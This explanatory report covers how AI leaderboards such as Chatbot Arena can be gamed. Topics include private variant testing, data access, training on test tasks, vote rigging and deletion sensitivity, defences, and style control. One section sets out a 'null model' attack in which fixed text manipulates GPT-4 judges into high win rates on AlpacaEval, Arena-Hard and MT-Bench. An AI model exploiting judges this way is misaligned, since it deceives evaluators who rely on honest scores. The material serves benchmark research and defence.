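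The audit shows that, at least in early 2025, it was established practice at a few large companies to test several variants privately. It does not show how much the companies gained, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the variants' scores. They could not tell whether the Maverick that scored 1417 was the best of the 27, or even one of them.

Singh and colleagues offer circumstantial evidence that the practice was older. An experimental Gemini model from Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini regained the lead a day later. They argue that no company develops a new model from scratch in a week, so Google must have had several in testing. That is plausible, although a company could have had an updated model ready by coincidence.

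Arena's main defence is that private testing helps developers find their best model, which also benefits users. This argument works if the developer then releases the model that voters preferred. With Llama 4, Meta got publicity from the version of Maverick that voters preferred but released a different version for download.

### Who gets the data

Arena also gives developers data. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to the model, and those prompts show what Arena's voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the number of battles its models had played. Google had 19.2% and OpenAI had 20.4%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they had 62.8%, 68 times the combined share of a group of academic and non-profit laboratories that included Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI.

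The audit divides models into proprietary models, which only their developers can run; open-weight models, which anyone can download; and fully open-source models, which have freer licences. In the table, the number of proprietary models is the total of 243 minus the other two groups, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Type of model | Models | Share of data | Average share per model |
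|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

The gap is much smaller per model than in total. A proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight one and 2.4 times as much as a fully open-source one. Much of the difference between companies comes from how many models they enter, as Arena argued.

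Arena objected that the audit put open-source models at 8.8%, when Arena's own statistics showed 40.9% for open models. Arena counted every model that people can download, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, whereas the 8.8% covered only the fully open-source group. Adding the two open groups in the table gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The objection was fair if "open source" is read in its looser everyday sense, but it does not change how much data each group received.

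Having a sample of Arena's prompts helps a developer because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that reached Cohere in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting near-copies. Within a single month, duplicates made up a fifth of the prompts on average. A developer with a large sample of last month's prompts therefore has part of next month's test, which weakens the usual argument that a preference arena can't leak.

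Private testing increases the number of prompts a developer collects. When Cohere went from one variant on the site to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer with 27 variants has more models to choose from for release and more prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues think companies probably use the prompts to improve their scores, and they showed in an experiment that training on such data raises results on Arena-Hard. But the audit contains no record of what any other company did with its prompts.

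### How often a model appears

The audit also measured how often Arena chose each model, as the percentage of a day's battles in which the model appeared. Google's and OpenAI's highest percentages on any day were both 34%, compared with 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, the lowest.

The highest daily percentage is a poor summary of how a site treats a company. The 5,800 battles come to about 65 a day over three months, so a single day's percentage has a wide margin of error. Picking the highest of many daily percentages also inflates the result, just as picking the best of many variants inflates a score. A company with more models gets more chances at a high value. This noise is unlikely to produce a tenfold gap, but the gap in average rates was probably smaller.

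Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this gives visitors a better experience. Under the rules it published on 27 May 2025, using the name LMArena, a new model had a weight of 5 until it had collected 3,000 votes and a weight of 1 after release, but models in the top ten had a weight of 3. A top-ten model would thus appear about three times as often as another model of the same age.

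Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to return to a method its founders had proposed, which more often shows the pairs of models whose relative strength is least certain. Visitors who came to use good models for free would then see more bad answers, but their votes would do more to narrow the margins of error for neglected models. Arena now says that it reweights the votes so that scores stay unbiased however often it shows each model. Reweighting corrects the bias, but a rarely shown model still has a wider margin of error, and its developer still gets fewer prompts.

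### Retired models

Arena's published code listed 47 models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, and described these as silently deprecated. Since 47 and 205 add up to 252, at least nine models must be in both groups. Between 158 and 196 models therefore nearly disappeared without being listed, more than three times the number Arena had announced as retired.

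Retirement affected open models somewhat more, with 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Arena's rules explain part of the difference. They allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer members, or if more than three companies offered better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues counter that price is hard to apply to models the site hosts for free, and that some retired models met neither condition.

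Retiring a model can also distort the ranking of those that remain. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one model's chance of beating another stays constant, but Arena's prompts change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Suppose model B nearly always beats model D on the prompts common this year, but usually fails to beat it on those common next year. If D stays, B's rating falls as the prompts change, but if Arena retires D early, B keeps its old wins and never faces D on the new prompts.

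Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and 2,000 battles. Retiring one model halfway through changed the order of all four. They gave the models sharply different strengths on the two kinds of prompt (model B's chance of beating model D fell from 90% to 20%), so the simulation shows that the distortion is possible, but not how large it is on Arena. With hundreds of models and smaller differences between tasks, the effect on any one model's rank could be slight.

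### Two pairs of models

Singh and colleagues entered two pairs of their own models on Arena in March 2025 to measure directly how much a second attempt helps. The first pair were the identical copies that scored 1069 and 1052. Both were Aya Vision 8B, and Arena's staff did not know they were the same model. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way.

Combining the two margins gives a difference of 17 points, plus or minus 30, which supports Arena's reply that the gap was noise. (Arena gives the lower score as 1054.) Arena also complained that the first version of the paper left out the confidence intervals it had supplied, and the later version includes them. Because the copies were the same, comparing them can't show that testing improves a model. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a developer free to publish either score could have moved up five places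 by luck.

The second pair was two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, both finalists for release by Cohere's internal measures. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models between them. Voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version, even though these intervals also overlap slightly, because two independent errors are seldom both at their extremes. The estimated difference is 38 points, with a range from about 4 to about 72.

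This pair is closer to what developers do, and it shows that versions which look equally good on a company's own tests can differ on Arena. It can't show whether the version voters preferred was also more capable. Each version did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, and the paper reports no measure besides benchmarks and Arena votes that could settle the question. Singh and colleagues kept the experiment small because each test took up unpaid voters' time.

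### How Arena changed its rules

In its reply, Arena promised to state openly that developers may test several variants, mark retired models clearly, and label some scores as provisional. The May 2025 policy included all three changes. In that policy, Arena also promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, so that others could reproduce the ranking.

At first, a company could avoid the provisional label by testing no more than 10 variants in parallel. Arena replaced that label with a "preliminary" one in September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Under Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, the new label applies to any model that the site tested anonymously before release, even if the developer tested only one variant. The label stays until the model has "enough" new votes, but the policy no longer sets a number, which was previously 2,000, so outsiders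 can't check when a label should come off.

That policy can be compared with the five changes that Singh and colleagues had called urgent.

| Recommendation in the audit | Arena's rules of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Arena gives the scores to the developer alone, who can also withdraw a variant early |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Developers may test several, within the site's capacity |
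| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Arena decides by availability, age, price and score |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly adopted. Chances are usually equal, but new and leading models can appear more often |
| List all retired models publicly | Adopted |

Arena has agreed to be more open about its own decisions, but developers can still test many variants and withhold the weaker scores. The leaderboard shows that a score is preliminary, but not whether it is the best of 2 or the best of 40. The rules are stricter for released models, whose developers can't stop the test or suppress the score once Arena has started testing.

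Other provisions deal with what Meta did. A model must be publicly available to appear on the leaderboard, and its developer must keep it available for at least 30 days. A developer can list a model before release only if it publicly commits to releasing the model within two weeks of the score's publication and confirms in writing that the listed and released models are identical. Under these rules, Meta would have had to release the experimental Maverick or lose its place. A developer could still publicize a score for up to two weeks before releasing the model. It could also comply by releasing a chat-tuned version under a separate name, however different that version is from the one customers use for other work.

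The April 2026 policy also let a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions its public model receives on Arena. These instructions can change the length and tone of answers, so the ranked version could differ from the one customers get by default, even with identical weights. A later version of the policy omits the sentence that allowed this choice. It also restricts the leaderboard to models that are available worldwide and come from their original developer.

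Arena's rules on data have become less specific. The April 2026 policy describes Arena as releasing "a fraction of the data" and omits the earlier promise to publish every vote. It also drops the rule that a developer testing an unreleased model would receive samples of at most 20% of the votes. If Arena publishes less than it did in 2025, it would be harder to repeat an audit like the one by Singh and colleagues, which relied mostly on Arena's own data.

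Arena has occasionally recalculated a model's score from recent votes only, which would remove any luck carried over from earlier testing. In July 2026 it did this for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its leaderboards, using votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in the changelog, but the recalculation shows that it could do the same for every model it tests privately, counting only votes cast after release.

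Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). In its announcement, Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it had begun to fill that role. Its revenue comes from selling detailed performance analyses to AI developers and other companies, a service it opened in September 2025. Arena had already written its permission for multiple variants into its rules that May, so sales of the service can't have been the original reason for it. But those sales could make the permission harder to withdraw, because Google, which had 10 private variants in the audit, is now a customer.

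## Experiments that raise a score without raising the ability

Arena's records show that companies tested many variants and collected many prompts, but not how much this raised their scores. Researchers can measure such effects by raising a score on purpose and checking what else changes.

### Training on Arena's data

Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain from the data that Arena shares. They fine-tuned a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) three times, each time for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, and changed only the mix of examples. Samples from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mix, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

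Each version then answered the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Singh and colleagues also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to see whether any gain carried over to a different kind of test.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

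The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% to 49.9%, and most of the gain came with the first 30%. Against the same opponent, that change corresponds to about 200 points on Arena's scale, far more than the gain from picking the best of many variants. This conversion assumes human voters would agree with GPT-4o.

Arena rejected this assumption, and its objection is right about the size of the effect. Arena's visitors bring mostly new prompts, and they may not reward what GPT-4o rewards. The 500 prompts came from Arena, so some may also have been in the training mixture. But Singh and colleagues trained only three versions and did not try to find the best settings, whereas a company could try hundreds of versions. Entering the 0% and 70% versions on Arena and counting the votes would test the assumption directly.

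Singh and colleagues conclude from the MMLU results that the gains are specific to Arena's kind of prompt. One multiple-choice exam is weak evidence for that, because a model could get better at answering open-ended requests of every kind without learning more law or chemistry, and its MMLU score would not rise. The small drops in MMLU score don't show much harm either, since the version with the most Arena data lost less than the one with 30%. A stronger check would use open-ended requests from another source, with answers judged by people.

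### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, estimated how much of the apparent progress in language models came from training on the test task. They tested 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been separately trained as assistants. The models had 70 million to 70 billion parameters and were tested on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems.

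Developers tend to spend more computing power on newer models, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much higher the newer models score at equal computing power. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

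They then gave every model the same extra training before the test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this training, the newer models' lead was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The older models had gained far more from it, and some had been guessing beforehand.

In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reproduced the newer models' lead using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by slightly more than the newer models had. When both groups then received the full extra training, the gap closed again.

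Practice with multiple choice explains the newer models' lead better than memorised test questions do. The researchers compared the two explanations using two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, which normally score a model by how probable it finds each possible answer. In that format the newer models had no unusual lead, but one appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with lettered options to choose from. Having memorised the questions should have helped in both formats.

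The MMLU result supports a stronger conclusion than the GSM8K result. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026), the training data for MMLU consisted largely of reading-comprehension questions. Such questions can hardly teach a model medicine or history, so the newer models' lead on MMLU probably came from familiarity with the format. But the 600,000 mathematics problems used for GSM8K may teach mathematics as well as the format, so the older models may have caught up by learning mathematics that the newer ones already knew.

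### Rankings after equal tuning

The tune-before-test protocol gives every model the same training before testing, which in theory also removes the incentive to train for a benchmark. If unequal preparation distorts scores, equal preparation should make different benchmarks agree more about which models are best. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks. They tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 tuned models.

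Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which compares how two benchmarks order every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Giving every model the same tuning raised the average τ between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ordered an average of 24% of model pairs differently before tuning and 12% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest changes came on tests that had seemed to measure something unusual. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had an average τ of 0.23 with the other benchmarks before tuning and 0.74 after.

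Zhang and colleagues have evidence that tuning did not produce this agreement by making all the models alike in some superficial way. Base models that were better at predicting ordinary text before any tuning also tended to score higher after it, so the new rankings seem to reflect something the models already had.

The choice of benchmarks may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of anomalies during tuning, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models. The rankings show how good a model could become at a task after training, which matters to a company that plans to adapt it. Zhang and colleagues accept that someone who will use the model without further training still needs the ordinary score.

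The protocol also requires the evaluator to choose which collection of examples to tune models on, and that choice could easily decide a close ranking. Wang and Heckel tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on the collection.

Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer, which the model practises on first. The model then works through the benchmark's own questions without the answers and is rewarded for matching the majority answer among its own attempts. Using a different starting question changed the accuracy by less than one point. Practising on the test questions could amount to contamination, so they also trained models on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores were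 nearly the same on both halves.

They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, and to versions that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models had the same practice, that average lead nearly vanished. One version, which DeepSeek had trained on the output of a stronger model, stayed ahead, so some fine-tuning does seem to add lasting ability.

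The 27-point figure comes from the developers' own papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores themselves. Differences in how the groups ran the tests may therefore account for part of the change.

### One answer to every question

The experiments with extra training leave some doubt about how much ability changed. Zheng, Pang and colleagues removed that doubt in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) by testing a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. It has no ability, so any score above the minimum is a failure of the grading.

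They entered it in three benchmarks, all judged by a GPT-4 model from November 2023: AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench (80 two-part questions). They prepared the text without looking at the benchmarks' questions.

| Benchmark | Null model | Best genuine model, verified, by October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
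| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Texts that simply asked the judge for a high grade, or claimed to deserve one, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful text exploited a weakness in how the judge processed the material it had to compare. AlpacaEval's length adjustment, a defence against padding, raised the null model's win rate because it favoured the model's short answer. Without the adjustment, the win rate was 76.9%.

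Anyone who read the answers would notice the trick, so no company could use it openly. Zheng and colleagues warn that a cheat could use a language model to write less obvious text, but they did not test this. They also tried the attack on two Llama 3 models as judges. None of these judges is current in 2026, so the results don't show whether newer ones resist the attack. Benchmark operators could find out by entering their own null model whenever they change the judge.

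### How few votes decide first place

Human voters would reject a null model, but a ranking built on their votes has other weak points. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes someone would have to delete to change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking exactly. The method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader, but the exact recalculation confirms every change it reports.

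| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.015%) |
| Arena, questions about images | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| Arena, web design | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Arena, web search | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

The two votes in the first row were losses by one version of GPT-4 to the models in 43rd and 45th place. Removing those votes moved it above another version of GPT-4. Upsets carry extra weight in the Bradley–Terry model because each vote shifts a model's estimated strength roughly in proportion to how surprising the result was. The surprise is 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent and 0.95 for a loss to an opponent the model should beat 95% of the time.

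The result shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. Huang and colleagues picked the two most damaging votes out of 57,477, and losing two random votes would almost never change the ranking. The basketball data were almost as fragile, despite having nearly twice as many games as Arena had votes, so the problem is close competition and is not peculiar to AI arenas. Arena's confidence intervals are supposed to show such ties, but Huang and colleagues also found cases in which a model was alone in first place according to the intervals and lost that status after a few votes were deleted.

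MT-Bench was much more robust. Huang and colleagues say this is probably because its voters were experts and its questions were designed to separate strong models from weak ones. It also compared only six models, which leaves more room for large gaps between adjacent models in the ranking.

### Rigged votes

Anyone can add votes to Arena, but deleting them requires access to its records. A dishonest voter first has to work out which model wrote which anonymous answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports more than 95% accuracy in recognising a chosen model for most of the models tested.

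The same paper used a record of about 1.7 million real votes to simulate an attacker who votes only when the chosen model appears. Moving one of the top five models by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes, and moves of up to four places rarely took more than 5,000. Models at the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer genuine votes to outweigh. The last-placed model rose four places with 381 votes, while the fifth-placed model needed 3,127 to reach first.

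Those 3,127 votes required about 206,000 battles because the attacker had to wait for the chosen model to appear. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that avoids the wait by voting in every battle. The Bradley–Terry model estimates all strengths together, so a vote against a close rival helps the chosen model even in battles that don't include it. In the paper's simulations, hundreds of battles were enough to raise a model's rank this way, while an attacker who waited for the chosen model needed at least 10,000 to raise it by one place.

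*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studied further methods on a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes for 55 models. With up to 10,000 dishonest votes, 23 of the 55 models could rise more than ten places, and the largest rise was 20 places. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes.

Two of the methods involve no false votes. In one, a voter sends only prompts that the favoured model handles well, such as prompts in a particular language, and votes honestly. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place on prompts in Hungarian. In the other, someone enters extra copies of a third model that tends to lose to the favoured model but beat its rivals. Each method raised some models by as many as 15 places. Together they raised one model by 45 places, but only nine models rose more than ten, so the largest rise is a poor guide to the usual effect.

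Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. At that rate, the 2,000 votes would become about 185,000 on Arena's text leaderboard, which had 9.2 million votes in November 2026. But Min and colleagues used hundreds of votes to move models on a record of 1.7 million, so total size doesn't reliably show how safe any one rank is. Crowding matters more than total size. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of rivals within 50 points above a model best predicted how far dishonest votes could lift it. Arena's top models are crowded, but they also tend to have many votes, which makes them harder to move.

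### Defences against rigging

No site can stop an attacker who pays many real people to vote, but it can make the attack expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, whose researchers worked with Arena's developers, breaks the cost into three parts:

cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of recognising the model

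Without any defences, only the last part of the cost matters, and the paper puts it at about $440. Requiring people to log in makes each account more expensive, and limiting how much each account can do means the attacker needs more of them. Rejecting previously used prompts would force the attacker to prepare a new way of recognising the model each time, at about $2.20 per prompt, so an attack that needs 18,000 battles would cost about $40,000. However, developers have the strongest motive to cheat, and they may be able to recognise their own models' text without such preparation.

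Checking for suspicious voting patterns works against careless attackers. In tests, a statistical check caught attackers who voted at random in battles that didn't include their chosen model. It missed those who followed the public ranking in these battles, because their votes looked normal. Publishing slightly altered scores would expose them, since they would copy the errors, but it would also make the leaderboard less accurate for honest readers.

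Detecting false votes doesn't help when people vote honestly on slanted prompts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that many prompts of one kind can't dominate. They also tested a defence against extra copies of models, a formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It cut the largest possible rise from 15 places to 8, but the average rise increased slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. A simpler defence is to stop anyone from entering many similar models at once, though that would also restrict the private testing that Arena allows.

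All of these attacks were tested on copies of old votes, not on the live site. Arena said in early 2025 that it knew of no attempt to rig its leaderboard. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because a careful attack would look like ordinary voting.

These experiments show that gaming can raise a score, and roughly by how much, but they can't show how often developers do it, because the researchers did the gaming themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues come closest to answering that question, because they measured models that developers had released. Several of those developers had said openly that they added question-and-answer material to early training or chose their data by its effect on benchmark scores.

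## Style control: adjusting arena votes for length and formatting

A developer can win more votes by training a model to write longer answers with more headings and lists. The tuned version of Llama 4 on Arena wrote this way. The votes are honest, so defences against rigging don't help. Style control instead changes how the ranking is calculated. It estimates how much voters reward length and formatting in general, then removes that effect from each model's score.

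### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, adjusted for length before Arena did. It gives a model 805 requests, has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and reports the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model. Its designers did not adjust for length at first, because human raters in their data had biases similar to the judge's. But once developers treated the benchmark as a leaderboard, they could exploit the judge's bias to a degree that probably would not have worked on people.

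In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they told it to be concise, its win rate fell to 22.9%.

Their correction starts by fitting this equation to the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers the model) = logistic(quality + length + instruction)

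The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero giving one half, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The quality term is the difference between the model and the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

where φ is the strength of the judge's taste for length. The tanh function flattens large differences, so going from a long answer to a very long one adds little. Dubois and colleagues then set the length term to zero and recalculate the average. The result estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's.

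With the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. An older GPT-4, from June 2023, wrote answers a little over half as long as the baseline's. Its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and it gained 20 places. The models that lost most were open-source ones trained on human feedback. This is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers, but doesn't prove it.

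The corrected ranking also agreed better with Arena's. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Closer agreement with Arena can't show that the length bias is gone, because Arena's voters also like long answers and Arena did not yet adjust for that. At most, it suggests that the judge had given length more weight than people do.

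A cheat could also exploit the correction by cutting short every answer that the model was going to get wrong. The regression would then attribute the losses to short answers, and removing the length term would discount them. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a small penalty on φ, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model first and to length only for what remains. Even with this penalty, the length adjustment raised the null model's win rate.

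### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry model

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post from August 2024, applied the same approach to Arena's human votes. The plain Bradley–Terry regression explains each vote by the strengths of the two models and nothing else. Style control adds four terms:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Here a and b are the two models' strengths, as before. The four z values measure how A's answer differs from B's in token count and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages. Each γ is a style coefficient, which measures how much voters reward the corresponding feature. If the answers match on all four features, every z is zero and the formula reduces to the one without style terms.

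Each z starts from a relative difference:

(A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value)

A 20-token gap matters more between short answers than between long ones, and the formula gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens. AlpacaEval's version would treat both gaps alike, because it divides every difference by the same standard deviation.

Arena estimates the model strengths and the style coefficients together, from the same votes. If strong models also tend to write long answers, a simple comparison of long answers with short ones would attribute some of the models' strength to length. The joint regression gives each model its own strength, so it estimates the effect of length mainly from battles in which a model writes more or less than it usually does against the same opponent. Arena ranks the models by their strengths alone, which amounts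 to predicting the votes if both answers had the same style.

AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient, φ, for each model, but Arena uses one coefficient per feature for all models. A single developer therefore has little chance of shifting Arena's length coefficient by truncating answers. The drawback is that Arena has to assume voters reward extra length equally for every model and question.

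### What a unit of length is worth

The first fit gave the coefficients below. Multiplying a coefficient by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Arena points. The last column is the chance that the answer with one more unit of the feature wins when the two models are equally strong.

| Feature | Coefficient | Arena points per unit | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 56.2% |
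| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 50.8% |
| Headers | 0.024 | 4 | 50.6% |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 50.5% |

The size of a unit depends on a step that LMSYS calls "normalize" but does not define. The word usually means rescaling a feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, which fits the post's stated aim of making the coefficients comparable. An answer twice as long as its rival has a relative difference in length of 0.33. If the standard deviation of that difference were 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, this would be 1.1 units, worth about 48 points.

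If model X wins 60% of its battles against model Y, it leads by 70 points. If X's answers are always one unit longer than Y's but have the same formatting, style control attributes 43 of those points to length. That leaves X a lead of 27 points, so it would win about 54% of battles between answers of equal length.

The coefficients also depend on which other features are in the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. Answers with lists and bold text tend to be longer, so their coefficients now included part of the effect previously attributed to length. The length coefficient could likewise include the effect of something that nobody has measured.

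### The first rankings with style control

The first adjusted ranking, from August 2024, moved some well-known models a long way.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
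| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, smaller and cheaper versions of their developers' main models, had ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell well below it when style was held equal. The changes were similar on Arena's harder prompts, where GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, yet Claude 3 Opus gained eight places when only formatting was controlled for and two when only length was. A model's change in rank depends on both the coefficient and how much the model's style differs from its rivals'. Voters had apparently marked Opus down mostly for writing plain text. But the formatting coefficients in the formatting-only fit also include some of the effect of length, so this division between the two effects is rough.

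The post's summary overstates how much style control raises Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It calls the rise substantial, but the model is sixth in the overall table with or without the adjustment, and it rises one place on hard prompts.

The adjustment still made a large difference the following spring. A copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows both sets of ranks from early April 2025, just before the Llama 4 launch. In the plain ranking, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 32nd and Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B was 37th, 14 points lower. With style control, Sonnet rose to 15th and Nemotron fell to 57th. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both.

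These changes show that style affects a model's rank, but they do not show that the adjusted ranking is more accurate. LMSYS opened its post by asking why Claude ranked so low when anecdotal experience suggested otherwise, and the adjusted ranking agreed better with what some users had noticed. The post has no independent measure of substance to check either ranking against.

### Tone, emoji and a new default

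In April 2025, LMArena tried adding the number of emojis and the tone of the answers to its style features in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone in each conversation into one of five classes, from very negative to very positive.

Length remained the largest influence, with a coefficient of 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. For emojis it was −0.004, close to zero. The tuned Llama 4's frequent emojis therefore probably did not win its votes, at least not apart from the cheerful tone that came with them. When Arena controlled for both style and tone, the tuned Llama 4 and xAI's Grok-3 lost places, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained.

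The effect of tone looks much larger before adjusting for which models wrote the answers and how long the answers were. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%. Recent models seemed more expressive than their predecessors, so some of this advantage may come from newer models being better.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of battles. Arena suggests this is because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun, then vote for it when it does. Voters' taste for a tone depends on the request, but the regression has only one coefficient for each tone.

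In April 2025, readers had to switch style control on. When LMArena relaunched its site that May, it described style control as one of the site's features. Style control had become the usual default by 26 August 2025, judging by a changelog entry announcing that the web search leaderboard would default to ordinary Bradley–Terry. Arena made this choice because style had different effects there and it wanted to study them. A reader comparing Arena scores from before and after that summer could therefore be comparing unadjusted scores with adjusted ones.

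Arena still controls for style by adding features to the Bradley–Terry model, which its 2026 FAQ describes as easy to extend. LMArena planned to add the terms for tone to every category, but the changelog, which begins in July 2025, does not mention them.

In May 2026, Arena added two terms unrelated to length or formatting to the regression for text, images, search and documents. The site had begun to turn some ordinary chats into battles, and it found that voters in those battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. The adjustment for position is easy to defend because, unlike length, the side of the screen on which an answer appears has nothing to do with its quality.

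### Loading time on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a rival preference arena in which users of Scale's chat application are sometimes asked to compare the next answer from their current model with one from another model. Besides differences in length and the number of formatting elements, the regression adjusts for differences in loading time and for whether a model was already part of the conversation.

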